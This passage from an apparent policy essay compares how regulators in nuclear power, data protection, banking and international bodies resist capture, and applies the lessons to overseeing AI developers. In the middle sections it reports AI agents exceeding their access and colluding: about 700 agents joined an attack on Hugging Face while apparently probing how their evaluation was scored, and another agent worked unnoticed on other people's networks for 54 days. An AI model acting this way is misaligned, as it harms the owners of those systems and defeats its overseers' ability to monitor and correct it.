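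Resident inspectors report to a regional office, and more senior officials there or at headquarters near Washington decide how to handle serious problems. In theory this combines the advantages of nearness and distance, since the inspector who knows the plant's staff doesn't have to punish them.

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio shows how oversight can fail both on site and at a distance. In 2002 workers found that acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the coolant. Resident inspectors had worked at the plant while the hole was forming and hadn't caught it. A few months before the discovery, NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of 2001 for crack inspections, but senior officials working hundreds of kilometres away let it run until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general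 concluded that a wish to spare the owner money had largely driven that decision, although the agency's chairman disagreed.

Separation might have helped in one banking case. In 2011 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York assigned an examiner, Carmen Segarra, to Goldman Sachs. She said that the Fed official who supervised Goldman pressed her to soften her finding that the bank's conflict-of-interest policy was inadequate. The Fed fired her after seven months but denied that the finding was the reason, and a court threw out her lawsuit. If her account is right, an official with no daily dealings with Goldman might have treated the finding differently.

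Separating inspectors from decision-makers protects decisions from friendships formed at the site, but not from head office's worries about a firm's profits. Putting the inspectors' findings on record before anyone could overrule them would help, because a minister or agency head who let a developer continue would then at least have to explain why.

### A British office in San Francisco

In May 2024 the British government announced that its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, would open an office in San Francisco to recruit researchers there and work more closely with the laboratories. The institute published its first results on five models the same day, so it was already able to do some testing from London.

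The main advantage of the office is probably recruitment, since many of the people who can test frontier models live in the Bay Area and don't want to leave. Its staff can also hear what worries engineers before it appears in a report. But they have no right to enter OpenAI's building, and a developer can stop sharing unreleased models. The location also makes it easier for employers who can pay much more to recruit the institute's best testers.

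### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that committed the company to having embedded evaluators. These are outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as its staff. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

If the companies do this properly, it could give outsiders much more soft information than any AI regulator has now. An evaluator could see a safety test the company decided not to finish, or ask an engineer at lunch why a training run had restarted. She would also be more exposed to capture than almost any inspector in the studies above, because she would spend every day with the people she was assessing.

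The arrangement resembles the NRC's, except that federal rules require nuclear plants to give resident inspectors access, while AI developers have only promised it to evaluators. A developer could break that promise and say that it was protecting trade secrets.

The contract would determine who paid the evaluators and what they could publish. If the developer paid, the evaluators would face the same pressure as California's private auditors. If a government or a charity paid, it would have to compete with the laboratories for the same few people. Developers can reasonably ask evaluators to leave out details that would help someone steal a model, but a right to approve the whole report would go much further. When the nonprofit evaluator METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. To its credit, METR disclosed this, but readers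 can't know what a less cooperative company would have removed.

### What investigators saw after the Hugging Face attack

The investigation of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows what outsiders can learn when a developer gives them access. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It also concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation scored them. Hugging Face could hardly have worked this out from its own servers, because OpenAI held the records of the agents' messages to each other.

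METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that published reports on the attack, are both in Berkeley, across the bay from OpenAI. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Advocates of distance worry about shared careers like this, yet METR still published findings that embarrassed the company. The METR staff's experience probably helped them understand the records.

This is only one case, and OpenAI had good reasons to cooperate. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so refusing to let anyone investigate would have looked bad. A developer has less reason to invite investigators when nobody outside knows about an incident. METR also depended on OpenAI for free access to its models.

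| Arrangement | Who pays | Who can end access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident nuclear inspectors | The NRC, mostly from compulsory fees | The NRC; the plant must admit them | The NRC |
| AI Security Institute in San Francisco | The British government | The developer | The institute, within what it has agreed with developers |
| Embedded evaluators | Depends on the contract | The developer | Depends on the contract |
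| METR's Hugging Face investigation | METR, with free use of OpenAI's models | OpenAI | METR published the report, but OpenAI held the records |

Only the nuclear inspectors can stay when the firm wants them to leave. An AI law could give embedded evaluators the same right, pay them from a compulsory fee and let them publish after a short security review. It could do this wherever the regulator had its headquarters, as long as the laboratory was in a country where the law applied.

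OpenAI's employees were closest to the agent in the Medicare case, and they missed what it was doing for 54 days. An evaluator working in OpenAI's offices would probably have missed it too, unless her job included checking what internal agents did on other people's networks. With that job and live access to the logs, she might have caught it even from Canberra. She would then have needed the right to warn Services Australia without asking OpenAI first.

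## Whether the host government controls the regulator it hosts

The government that hosts a regulator may be able to take away an inspector's job, budget or visa, even if she has a legal right to stay in the laboratory. It may also have its own reasons to please the firm she inspects.

International bodies try to limit a host government's control over them with a headquarters agreement, a treaty in which the host grants the body certain protections. The host's police usually can't enter the premises without permission. Its courts can't try staff for their official work, and its border officials must admit people who have business there. But these agreements cover only some of the ways a host could apply pressure.

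| Channel of control | What a host government could do | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Choose a friendly head or dismiss a strict one | A founding treaty under which all the members choose the head |
| Budget | Cut the regulator's money | A founding treaty under which the members share the cost |
| Entry visas | Keep out a particular inspector or expert | The headquarters agreement, if the host obeys it |
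| Local law | Search the offices, seize files or prosecute staff | The headquarters agreement, if the host obeys it |
| Economic reliance on the firms | Protect companies that bring tax revenue and jobs | Neither treaty; only a host that doesn't need the firms |

A national regulator has no headquarters agreement, so it depends on its own country's law for protection. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Congress probably can't protect the head of a powerful agency from dismissal. EU law offers stronger formal protection because it requires national data protection regulators to be completely independent. In 2014 the EU's top court ruled that Hungary had broken this rule by ending its data protection commissioner's term early. By then he had been out of office for more than two years, and he didn't get the job back.

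### Ireland and the one-stop shop

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is a good test of whether a host's economic reliance on firms weakens the regulator that oversees them. Meta, Microsoft, Google and TikTok all have their EU headquarters in Ireland, according to heise online's *Former meta-lobbyist becomes data protection officer*, and a few American companies pay a very large share of the country's corporation tax. Irish governments have tried hard to keep them. When the European Commission ordered Apple in 2016 to pay Ireland €13 billion in back taxes, Ireland joined Apple in fighting the order in court, and they lost in 2024.

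The Irish regulator matters outside Ireland because of a rule called the one-stop shop. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a company that handles personal data in several EU countries answers mainly to the regulator where it has its main European base. This spares the company a separate investigation in every country, but it also lets the company choose its regulator by choosing where to put that base. A Polish Facebook user, for example, relies on officials in Dublin because Facebook has its European base there.

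Other countries' regulators can still object after the lead regulator investigates and sends them a draft decision. If the lead regulator rejects a reasoned objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, on which the heads of the national regulators sit. The board normally has a month to decide by a two-thirds majority, and can take a second month over a complex case, according to its *Binding Decision 1/2023 on the dispute submitted by the Irish SA* (2023). If it still hasn't decided, it has two more weeks to decide by a simple majority. The lead regulator must then issue a final decision that follows the board's ruling.

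### The WhatsApp fine

In December 2018 Ireland's Data Protection Commission began investigating whether WhatsApp, which belongs to Facebook's parent company, had told people clearly enough what it did with their data. Two years later it proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Eight other regulators objected, according to the commission's *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd* (2021). One, from Germany, calculated that the fine would be at most 11 cents for each person affected.

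Ireland's data protection regulator had found that WhatsApp's infringements were very serious and that the company had been highly negligent, and it gave little weight to the points in the company's favour. But the European Data Protection Board (2021) found it unclear how this assessment had affected the proposed fine, and concluded that the fine was too small to deter WhatsApp.

The board told Ireland to base the fine on the turnover of the whole Facebook group. WhatsApp had argued that turnover mattered only for checking that a fine stayed below the legal maximum, but the board held that turnover could also help determine the amount. The board also found several infringements that Ireland had not, and shortened WhatsApp's compliance deadline from six months to three (Hunton Privacy Blog, 2021).

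Ireland then fined WhatsApp €225 million, up from the €30 million to €50 million it had proposed. The board had reached its decision in less than two months, after an Irish investigation that took two years to produce a draft.

### Meta's data transfers

In July 2022 the Irish commission proposed a much harsher measure against Meta, Facebook's parent company. It wanted to suspend Meta's transfers of Europeans' personal data to the United States, but it did not propose a fine. It found that the transfers were illegal because US law gave the data too little protection.

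None of the objecting regulators disputed Ireland's finding that Meta had broken the law, and several praised the analysis. The regulators of Austria, Germany, Spain and France wanted to fine Meta as well as suspend its transfers. Ireland replied that a fine would add nothing useful, and that Meta had made the transfers in good faith while the courts were still settling the law. The German regulators answered that the case had gone on so long that Meta must have known about the problem (European Data Protection Board, 2023). They also worried that other companies would conclude they could ignore the rules for years without being fined.

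The Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry concerning data transfers from the EU/EEA to the US* emphasises that only four of 47 regulators objected. That probably understates the opposition. The system covers only 30 countries, so the 47 seems to include each of Germany's many regional regulators, whose joint objection counts as one.

In April 2023 the board sided with the objectors. It told Ireland's regulator to start its calculation of the fine at between 20 and 100 percent of the legal maximum, according to the European Data Protection Board's *1.2 billion euro fine for Facebook* (2023). The following month the regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion and gave it five months to suspend the transfers.

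Meta never had to stop its data transfers to the United States, because the EU approved a new arrangement for them in July 2023, before the deadline. The two sides had announced a deal in principle in March 2022, so Ireland could have foreseen the approval when it wrote its draft. If the board had accepted that draft, Meta would have faced neither a fine nor an interruption to its business.

### The defence of the Irish commission

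The law firm Lewis Silkin, in its commentary on the WhatsApp decision, mentions a "long held view in Europe" that Ireland is too lenient on data protection. Defenders of Ireland's Data Protection Commission point to its workload, the total of its fines and the legal difficulty of its cases.

The Data Protection Commission has a heavy workload, which could explain why it is slow. It received 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45 percent more than the year before, and concluded 208 cross-border complaints as lead regulator, according to Mondaq's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*. But the workload doesn't explain the low fine in the WhatsApp draft, because by then the commission had already done the investigation and found the infringements serious.

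The commission has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, far more than any other data protection regulator in Europe. This is partly because it supervises many large companies. The European board also contributed a lot to the total, as it was responsible for all of Meta's €1.2 billion fine and at least €175 million of WhatsApp's. Those amounts are about 30 percent of the Irish total.

The strongest argument in the commission's defence is that its cases are legally difficult. Meta went to court two weeks after the commission opened the transfers case, and the challenge held up the investigation until May 2021. In 2025 the commission fined TikTok €530 million and ordered it to stop sending Europeans' data to China, but a court ruling has since made it reconsider that order, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026).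 Officials who expect a well-funded company to challenge every paragraph of a decision have good reason to be slow and cautious. They may also propose a smaller fine than they think the company deserves, because a smaller fine is easier to defend.

### Later court rulings

The Irish commission has also tried to limit the European board's power over it. After complaints in 2018 about how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp used personal data for advertising, the board told the commission to change its draft decisions and to investigate matters it had left out. The commission made most of the changes but sued over the order to investigate further, arguing among other things that this power would undermine national regulators' independence.

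In January 2025 the EU's General Court rejected this argument and dismissed the case. It also ordered the commission to pay the board's legal costs, as The Irish Times' *European court dismisses Irish watchdog's case against EU data board* (2025) reports. The court treated the one-stop shop as a convenience for companies that matters less than people's right to have their data protected.

Ireland may still be able to keep some investigations narrow. McCann FitzGerald's *General Court Upholds Broader Role for EDPB in OSS System* points out that the board's own guidelines let it order new lines of inquiry only when a case began with a complaint. The Irish commission may therefore keep control over what it investigates when it opens a case on its own initiative, as it did with WhatsApp's transparency and Meta's data transfers.

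Companies can now challenge the board's decisions in court too. In February 2026 the EU's top court ruled that WhatsApp could challenge the 2021 decision directly, and sent the case back to the General Court to decide whether the board had been right (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The action brought by WhatsApp Ireland against Binding Decision 1/2021*, 2026). The ruling also allowed Meta's challenge over the €1.2 billion fine to go ahead (Newman, *Meta’s appeal against record-high GDPR fine unlocked after EU court ruling*, 2026). If the companies win, the board's decisions to overrule Ireland will have had little lasting effect.

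### A commissioner from Meta

The European board can change an Irish decision, but it has no say in who runs the Irish commission. In 2025 the Irish cabinet approved the appointment of Niamh Sweeney as one of the commission's three commissioners. She had been Facebook's chief lobbyist in Ireland and later handled public policy for WhatsApp in Europe. Her five-year term began on 13 October, according to IAPP's *New Irish Data Protection Commissioner Niamh Sweeney addresses scrutiny over her appointment* (2026).

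The interview panel included a lawyer who had worked for technology companies, and another candidate complained about this (Irish Examiner's *'Outrage' as former tech giant lobbyist appointed to Data Protection Commission*). The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, then asked the European Commission to act, saying Ireland had failed to make the process independent and impartial. A spokesman replied that the Commission was "not empowered to take action with respect to those appointments", according to RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster. The Irish justice department, which had overseen the process, said it was "fully satisfied" (Irish Examiner's *Department 'fully satisfied' with appointment of ex-Meta lobbyist to Data Protection Commission*).

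Sweeney's appointment shows that the host government can choose a regulator's leaders without consulting the other countries whose citizens depend on them. She may turn out to be a strict regulator, since she knows how Meta, her former employer, argues, and her two colleagues don't share her background. Nobody has shown that she has favoured Meta.

### Dependence or caution?

The Irish commission's record is hard to explain if the government was directing it to protect American companies. The commission proposed suspending Meta's data transfers, which threatened the company far more than a fine did. Meta had told investors that without a legal way to transfer data, it would probably have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe. In 2025 the commission also fined Ireland's own Department of Social Protection €550,000 over its use of biometric data.

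Luxembourg is even smaller than Ireland and hosts Amazon's European headquarters. Its regulator fined Amazon €746 million in 2021, after reportedly proposing more than $400 million in its first draft. This suggests that relying on a large American employer is not enough to explain Ireland's small proposed fines.

The two Irish drafts look more like the work of a cautious regulator that dislikes large fines than of one that takes orders from ministers. There is no public evidence that a minister intervened in either case. But a regulator can know what its government wants without being told, and a government that values an industry may prefer to appoint cautious people. Ireland's economic reliance on the industry could have contributed in these ways, and we can't rule that out from the drafts alone.

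The comparison with Ireland probably understates the danger for a regulator in a frontier developer's home country. Ireland hosts the European offices of American companies, while California has their headquarters, their best-paid staff and many of their shareholders. The EU's AI Act avoids the Irish problem for frontier models by having the AI Office supervise them, rather than national regulators.

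### Visas for the United Nations

An international body would avoid some of this control because several governments could appoint its head and fund it. It would still need the host to let people into the country. The United Nations' 1947 headquarters agreement with the United States forbids American authorities to obstruct people travelling to the UN on official business, regardless of US relations with their governments. A tribunal of three arbitrators is supposed to settle disputes over the agreement.

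In November 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the leader of the Palestine Liberation Organization, who wanted to address the UN General Assembly in New York. It accused him of condoning terrorism and relied on a national security reservation that Congress had attached when it approved the UN headquarters agreement. The UN's legal counsel thought the refusal breached the agreement. The assembly voted 154 to 2 to move its debate on Palestine to Geneva rather than wait for a tribunal, and Arafat spoke there in December.

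The United States did much the same in 2025. Shortly before that year's General Assembly, it refused or revoked the visas of the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, and about 80 other officials, but exempted the Palestinians' permanent mission to the UN. The assembly voted 145 to 5 to let Abbas speak by video.

The headquarters agreement didn't get either man into New York, but it had protected the PLO's UN office earlier in 1988, when the US government tried to close the office under a new anti-terrorism law. The International Court of Justice advised that the United States had to accept arbitration, but the United States refused. The office stayed open because an American judge applied the agreement, ruling that Congress had not clearly meant to override it.

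An AI regulator would find it harder to work around a visa refusal, because a president can give a speech by video but an expert may need to examine a model's weights in a secure room. A government could also make a more plausible security argument for excluding a Chinese computer scientist from that room than for stopping a politician from giving a speech. China could exclude an American from a similar room at its new AI organisation in Shanghai. A small neutral host such as Switzerland would have less reason to exclude either expert, though larger countries might put pressure on it.

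### Sanctions on the court in The Hague

The International Criminal Court has a cooperative host, the Netherlands, and a headquarters agreement that protects its premises and staff. Its worst recent trouble has come from the United States, which is neither its host nor one of its members.

In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions against officials of the International Criminal Court, mainly because it had issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. By the end of that year the United States had sanctioned eight judges, the chief prosecutor and both his deputies. It sanctioned the last two of those judges in December, three days after they voted to reject an Israeli appeal.

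Sanctions of this kind freeze a person's American assets and forbid American companies and citizens to provide services to them. The prosecutor, Karim Khan, lost access to his Microsoft email account, and a British bank froze his accounts. One of the judges, Nicolas Guillou of France, said that companies including Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts, and that Expedia had cancelled his hotel booking in France. Even European banks often refuse customers under American sanctions, because the banks need access to the dollar system.

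The court took precautions in case the United States sanctioned the whole institution. It paid its staff in advance for the rest of 2025, and in the autumn it decided to replace Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, a German open-source package. Microsoft said it had never stopped providing services to the court as a whole.

The Dutch headquarters agreement couldn't prevent any of this, because it binds the Netherlands and not American companies. An EU law can forbid European firms to comply with certain foreign sanctions, but the EU had not applied it to these sanctions by the end of 2025. The sanctions didn't make the court withdraw Netanyahu's warrant, but they made its officials' lives much harder, which could discourage good candidates from applying.

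An AI regulator in Europe could be even more exposed than the court. It would need powerful computers to test models, and would probably rent many of them from Microsoft, Google or Amazon. Google is a frontier developer, and Microsoft is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. The regulator would therefore depend on the companies it was overseeing, or on their investors, and the American government could stop them from serving it. To reduce that risk, the regulator would have to buy its own computers and move its money and records to European suppliers before a dispute began.

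The comparison is limited because the United States has objected for decades to the court's power over American citizens and allies, but might tolerate an AI regulator that it had helped to create. Even so, a regulator that fined an American developer or stopped a model's release would make enemies in the United States too.

### Inspectors in Vienna, facilities in Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency is based in Vienna, and Austria has very little to gain from lenient nuclear inspections. Austria built one nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf, but its voters decided in 1978 not to let it open. A headquarters agreement protects the agency's offices and lets its staff enter the country.

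Austria doesn't control the agency's budget either. The members share the cost roughly according to the size of their economies, so the United States is asked for about a quarter and Austria for less than 1 percent. A board of 35 member states appoints the agency's head, with the approval of all the members. Nearly all the ways a host could control the agency are therefore unavailable or very limited.

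The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors still need a government's cooperation to enter nuclear sites outside the agency's host country. Iran is legally bound to accept inspections because it has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and signed an inspection agreement with the agency. But it controls its own borders and can reject individual inspectors, and in 2023 it barred several of the agency's most experienced ones.

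On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran had broken its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran accused the agency of giving its attackers a pretext. In early July it enacted a law suspending cooperation, and within days the agency's remaining inspectors left the country.

Some inspectors returned in late August 2025 to watch the refuelling of the Bushehr power station. In September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on steps towards resuming inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void in November, after the agency's board demanded more information. Before the attacks, the agency estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. In November it still could not verify where that uranium was.

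Austria could not have changed this. The agency could report Iran to the UN Security Council, but it had no police to force entry at Isfahan. International sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 because Britain, France and Germany triggered them.

The country that hosts the regulator can interfere with its staff and offices, though a headquarters agreement can limit this. The country where a facility is located can keep inspectors out, so the regulator also needs an inspection agreement with that country. For example, a treaty with Switzerland could let a Kenyan AI inspector work in Geneva, but she would still need an American visa and a right under American law to enter a laboratory in San Francisco.

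When a regulator is in a developer's home country, the same government usually hosts both. That government can order the laboratory to admit inspectors, which makes entry much easier, but it can also stop the inspectors from asking. Regulators and the sites they inspect may share a host less often as developers build abroad. OpenAI and its partners are building a very large data centre in Abu Dhabi, and an American inspector would need the Emirati government's permission to enter it, though she could still require OpenAI to produce its logs in San Francisco.

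## Whether sharing control among governments makes oversight stricter or weaker

A regulator that many governments control should be harder to capture than one that depends on a single government. But the governments can also block each other, or each assume that another is dealing with a problem. If they divide oversight of the firms among themselves, a firm may be able to pick the most lenient regulator.

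No group of governments has run a joint regulator for AI developers. The best evidence comes from banking, where governments have shared supervision in several ways and economists have measured some of the results.

### Votes and vetoes

Suppose five governments run an AI regulator together, and a developer has done something that deserves a halt order. Suppose also that each government has an 80 percent chance of voting for the order, independently of the others. Any one of them acting alone would then halt the developer 80 percent of the time.

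If five governments each have an independent 80 percent chance of voting for a halt, an order that needs all five votes has a 33 percent chance of passing (0.8⁵). An order that needs only three votes has a 94 percent chance, because two governments can hold back without blocking it.

If the developer captures one government, which then always votes no, a body that needs unanimity can never act. A majority body can still act if three of the other four governments vote yes, which happens 82 percent of the time. That makes it still slightly stricter than a single uncaptured government.

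| Who decides | Each would act 80% of the time | The same, with one government captured | Each would act 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One government | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| Five, by unanimity | 33% | 0% | 1% |
| Five, by majority | 94% | 82% | 32% |

Majority rule reinforces what most members already want, so it can make a regulator weaker as well as stricter. The last column shows that five reluctant governments voting by majority act less often than one reluctant government alone.

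The example also assumes that governments decide separately, which they often won't. They may all read the same report from the developer or fear the same American tariff. If the five always voted alike, they would order a halt 80 percent of the time under either rule. If they voted alike half the time and separately otherwise, they would order a halt 56 percent of the time under unanimity and 87 percent under majority rule. Similar views therefore make a halt more likely under unanimity and less likely under majority rule. They also make pressure more effective, because a tariff threat that changed three votes at once would prevent a halt even under majority rule.

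A treaty could let any single member order a temporary halt. In the example with five governments, at least one would halt a dangerous training run 99.97 percent of the time. But if each government had a 5 percent chance of wanting to halt a harmless run, this rule would halt it 23 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent under majority rule. A government could also abuse the power to delay a foreign rival.

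### State and federal examiners at the same banks

A state-chartered American bank answers to its state's banking department and to a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). A 1994 law led state and federal examiners to take turns at most of these banks, usually every 12 months, or every 18 months at smaller banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this rotation to compare the two kinds of examiner. The schedule didn't depend on a bank's health, so a weak bank couldn't choose the more lenient examiner.

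Examiners rate each bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (severe trouble). Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners made 62 percent of the downgrades at these banks, and state examiners made the rest. The federal share was 69 percent for downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55 percent of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades. The gap between federal and state examiners was widest in the rating for management, which probably depends most on an examiner's judgment.

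When it was the federal examiners' turn, banks also held more capital and reported more bad loans and lower profits, although their lending grew just as fast. Agarwal and colleagues found that some of these changes began in the two quarters before the federal examiners arrived. An AI developer that knew when the strict inspector was coming could prepare in the same way.

The economists found two main reasons for the state examiners' leniency. State examiners cared more about the local economy, and state agencies had less money and fewer skilled staff. Local unemployment explained more of the gap than anything else the economists tested. They found no support for the idea that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of working for them, although a 2012 draft by Agarwal and colleagues had listed industry capture as a partial explanation. A Californian AI inspector could similarly treat OpenAI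 gently out of concern for local jobs, even without wanting to work there.

Leniency may have done harm. States whose examiners were much softer than the federal ones had more bank failures, and banks that had received much softer ratings from their state examiners were more likely to end up in severe trouble later. The economists accept that these patterns don't prove that leniency caused the failures.

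State supervisors objected that two of the four economists worked for Federal Reserve banks, and a letter from the supervisors' association, CSBS (2012), is addressed to two of them at those banks. This is a real conflict of interest, but examiners from the FDIC, which is not part of the Federal Reserve, were also tougher than state examiners.

The study also shows that the form of sharing matters. Before the rotation began, state and federal supervisors both oversaw these banks all the time. Once they started taking turns, the banks' ratings improved compared with those of similar banks outside the scheme. Their capital fell slightly, and they reported fewer bad loans. The likely reason is that the strict examiner now came half as often. Governments that took turns inspecting OpenAI could weaken their oversight in the same way, even if one of them was very strict.

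### Banks that chose their regulator

The rotation stopped a bank from choosing its next examiner, but a bank could still change its regulators by changing its charter. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, did this in 2007, when one of its regulators was looking harder at how it valued houses and another disliked its riskiest mortgages. It converted to a savings bank, or thrift, which put it under the Office of Thrift Supervision.

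The Office of Thrift Supervision was also the main supervisor of Washington Mutual, a $300 billion thrift whose collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history. The FDIC insured the thrift's deposits and had some power to examine it. A congressional investigation cited by Agarwal and colleagues attributed the failure largely to inconsistent oversight by the two agencies, which delayed action. Fees from the thrifts it supervised funded the Office of Thrift Supervision, and Washington Mutual paid the most. Congress abolished the office after the crisis.

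Defenders of letting banks choose their regulator argue that competition makes regulators drop pointless rules, and that a bank should be able to escape a supervisor who treats it unfairly. These arguments are reasonable when a mistake hurts mainly the bank and its owners, but much weaker when a lenient decision harms people who had no part in choosing the regulator, as it would if a badly supervised AI agent broke into a hospital's computers.

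European governments have been moving away from letting firms choose which country supervises them. In April 2026 the European Central Bank supported a plan to transfer supervision of all crypto-asset firms from national authorities to the EU's securities regulator, according to CoinGeek. An interstate compact could reduce firms' choice among American states, but only among the states that join.

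### The ECB and the large banks

Until November 2014, each euro-area country supervised its own banks. The ECB then took over about 120 of the largest and left most of the others to national authorities.

*Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) compared different banks' exposures to the same company. Banks under the ECB had to increase the capital they held against these exposures, compared with banks that still had a national supervisor. Since the borrower was the same, riskier customers are unlikely to explain the difference. The paper also found that national supervisors had favoured larger banks, and that the ECB ended this.

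Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues (2019), in *Banking Supervision, Monetary Policy and Risk-Taking*, found a similar result in loan records from 15 European credit registers. They found that banks under supranational supervision lent less to risky companies and more to companies with no overdue loans. Stricter supervision thus changed who got credit as well as how much capital banks held.

Haselmann and colleagues also found that some of the riskiest lending moved to smaller banks, and that companies that depended on the more tightly supervised banks had lower sales and employment. A joint AI regulator that covered only the largest developers might likewise push dangerous work towards firms just below its threshold.

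Some of the tightening may have come from the review the ECB carried out before it took over supervision. It examined the books of 130 banks and found that 25 had been short of capital. A one-off clean-up like that could make any new supervisor look strict for a while, whether or not several countries controlled it.

### Joint teams

Each large bank now has a joint supervisory team of ECB and national staff. The team's leader is an ECB official, normally from outside the bank's home country, who has to move on after a few years. The national members know the local language, law and market, and many supervised the same bank before 2014. Their national authorities still employ them, so they may not want to embarrass colleagues who approved the bank's earlier decisions.

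A bank's home country can't veto what the team supervising it proposes. The proposal goes to a board with a member from each national authority and several from the European Central Bank (ECB), which usually decides by simple majority. The ECB's governing council then has up to ten working days to object, and if it doesn't, the decision takes effect. The supervisor can therefore proceed if the council does nothing, whereas inaction would block it under a unanimity rule.

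The euro area's experience is good evidence for a central body with majority voting and its own staff, but not for a committee in which every government keeps a veto.

Beck and Wagner argue in *Supranational Supervision* that supervision above the national level is more likely to be worthwhile when a bank's failure would do a lot of damage abroad and when the countries would bear similar costs from failures. AI easily meets the first condition, since a developer's mistake can cause harm almost anywhere. It falls well short of the second, because the United States hosts many of the developers and Fiji none. That may be a reason to begin with a smaller group of countries that have similar interests.

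### When local inspectors stop looking

Haselmann and colleagues concluded that the ECB treats banks more equally than local supervisors do but knows less about them. *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union* (Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2021) offers one explanation for why it knows less. In the paper's model, a central agency makes the decisions but relies on local supervisors to collect information. If the local supervisors think the agency will act on that information too harshly, they have less reason to collect it.

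An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an international agency can halt AI training runs but depends on a national inspectorate to check them. Of 100 planned runs, 10 have serious faults, 25 have moderate faults and 65 are safe. The inspectorate gains 10 points each time it gets a run with a serious fault halted. It loses 2 points each time anyone halts a run over a moderate fault, because it cares about the developer's jobs and revenue. Each check is harder than the one before, so the first takes 1/80 of a point off its score, the second 2/80, and so on.

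If the inspectorate made the decisions, it would halt only the runs with serious faults. Each check would have a 10 percent chance of gaining 10 points, so it would be worth 1 point on average. The inspectorate would stop after 80 checks, when the burden of another would exceed 1 point. By then it would have caught 8 of the 10 serious faults.

If the agency makes the decisions, it halts runs with moderate faults too. The inspectorate now also has a 25 percent chance of losing 2 points on each check, so an average check is worth only half a point to it, and it stops after 40 checks. The agency halts 14 runs instead of 8, which makes it look stricter, but it catches only 4 of the serious faults.

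The agency could send its own inspectors instead. Suppose they gain 2 points for stopping a moderate fault, which makes each check worth 1.5 points. Each check also costs them twice as much because they work far from the laboratory, so they would check 60 runs.

| Who checks | Who decides | Runs checked | Serious faults stopped | Moderate faults stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National inspectorate | National inspectorate | 80 | 8 | 0 |
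| National inspectorate | International agency | 40 | 4 | 10 |
| International agency | International agency | 60 | 6 | 15 |

A developer that understood the middle arrangement would take more care over moderate faults and less over serious ones. According to an early abstract of *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union*, whether banks take more risk depends on whether the agency's tougher standards outweigh its poorer information.

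The ECB's lack of information fits this model, but it doesn't show that national staff held anything back, because outsiders may simply find it harder to learn about a bank. The model still adds to the worries about certifying countries instead of firms, since national inspectors might look less hard for faults if foreign auditors could punish their country for them. Auditors would be less exposed to this risk if they could read a developer's logs themselves.

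### Swift

Banks use Swift's network to send each other payment instructions. Swift is a user-owned cooperative based in La Hulpe, near Brussels. About 12,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and territories use it, according to *The 2025 financial and market infrastructures and payment services report* (Versluys, 2025).

A breakdown at Swift could disrupt payments almost everywhere, but Belgian law governs the company. The central banks of the G10, a group of rich economies, therefore set up a joint oversight group under Belgian leadership, as the National Bank of Belgium's *Oversight of SWIFT* (2006) explains. Joint oversight began in 1998, according to Swift.

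The National Bank of Belgium monitors Swift from day to day and passes information to the other central banks that oversee it. Its *Financial Market Infrastructures and Payment Services* (2024) describes how they divide the rest of the work. A technical group does the fieldwork, and a group of senior officials sets the strategy and tries to reach decisions by consensus. A wider forum that includes other G20 central banks discusses the conclusions. In 2023, staff from several central banks took part in a week-long on-site review of the risks from Swift's suppliers.

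For more than 25 years, this arrangement relied on persuasion. The overseers didn't license Swift, and the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2005) stresses that their oversight did not amount to approval or certification. A 2025 Belgian law was meant to add binding rules on governance, risk and cybersecurity, and to let the Belgian central bank enforce them. Versluys expected the rules to apply fully to Swift in 2026, once the authorities had formally designated it.

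*Wetsvoorstel houdende het toezicht op aanbieders van financiële berichtendiensten* (Van den Heuvel, 2024), the bill behind that law, argued that voluntary oversight had reached its limits for some financial infrastructure. Van den Heuvel and his co-sponsors drafted it with technical help from Swift's overseers, which gave foreign central banks some influence over a Belgian law that only Belgian authorities could enforce.

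The central banks that oversee Swift have also left a serious problem for others to deal with. In June 2006 newspapers revealed that the US Treasury had been secretly obtaining Swift's payment records since shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It could subpoena them because Swift had an operating centre in the United States. The central banks had known for years but didn't alert the data protection authorities, because they regarded the matter as outside their job, which was financial stability, and considered themselves bound by secrecy.

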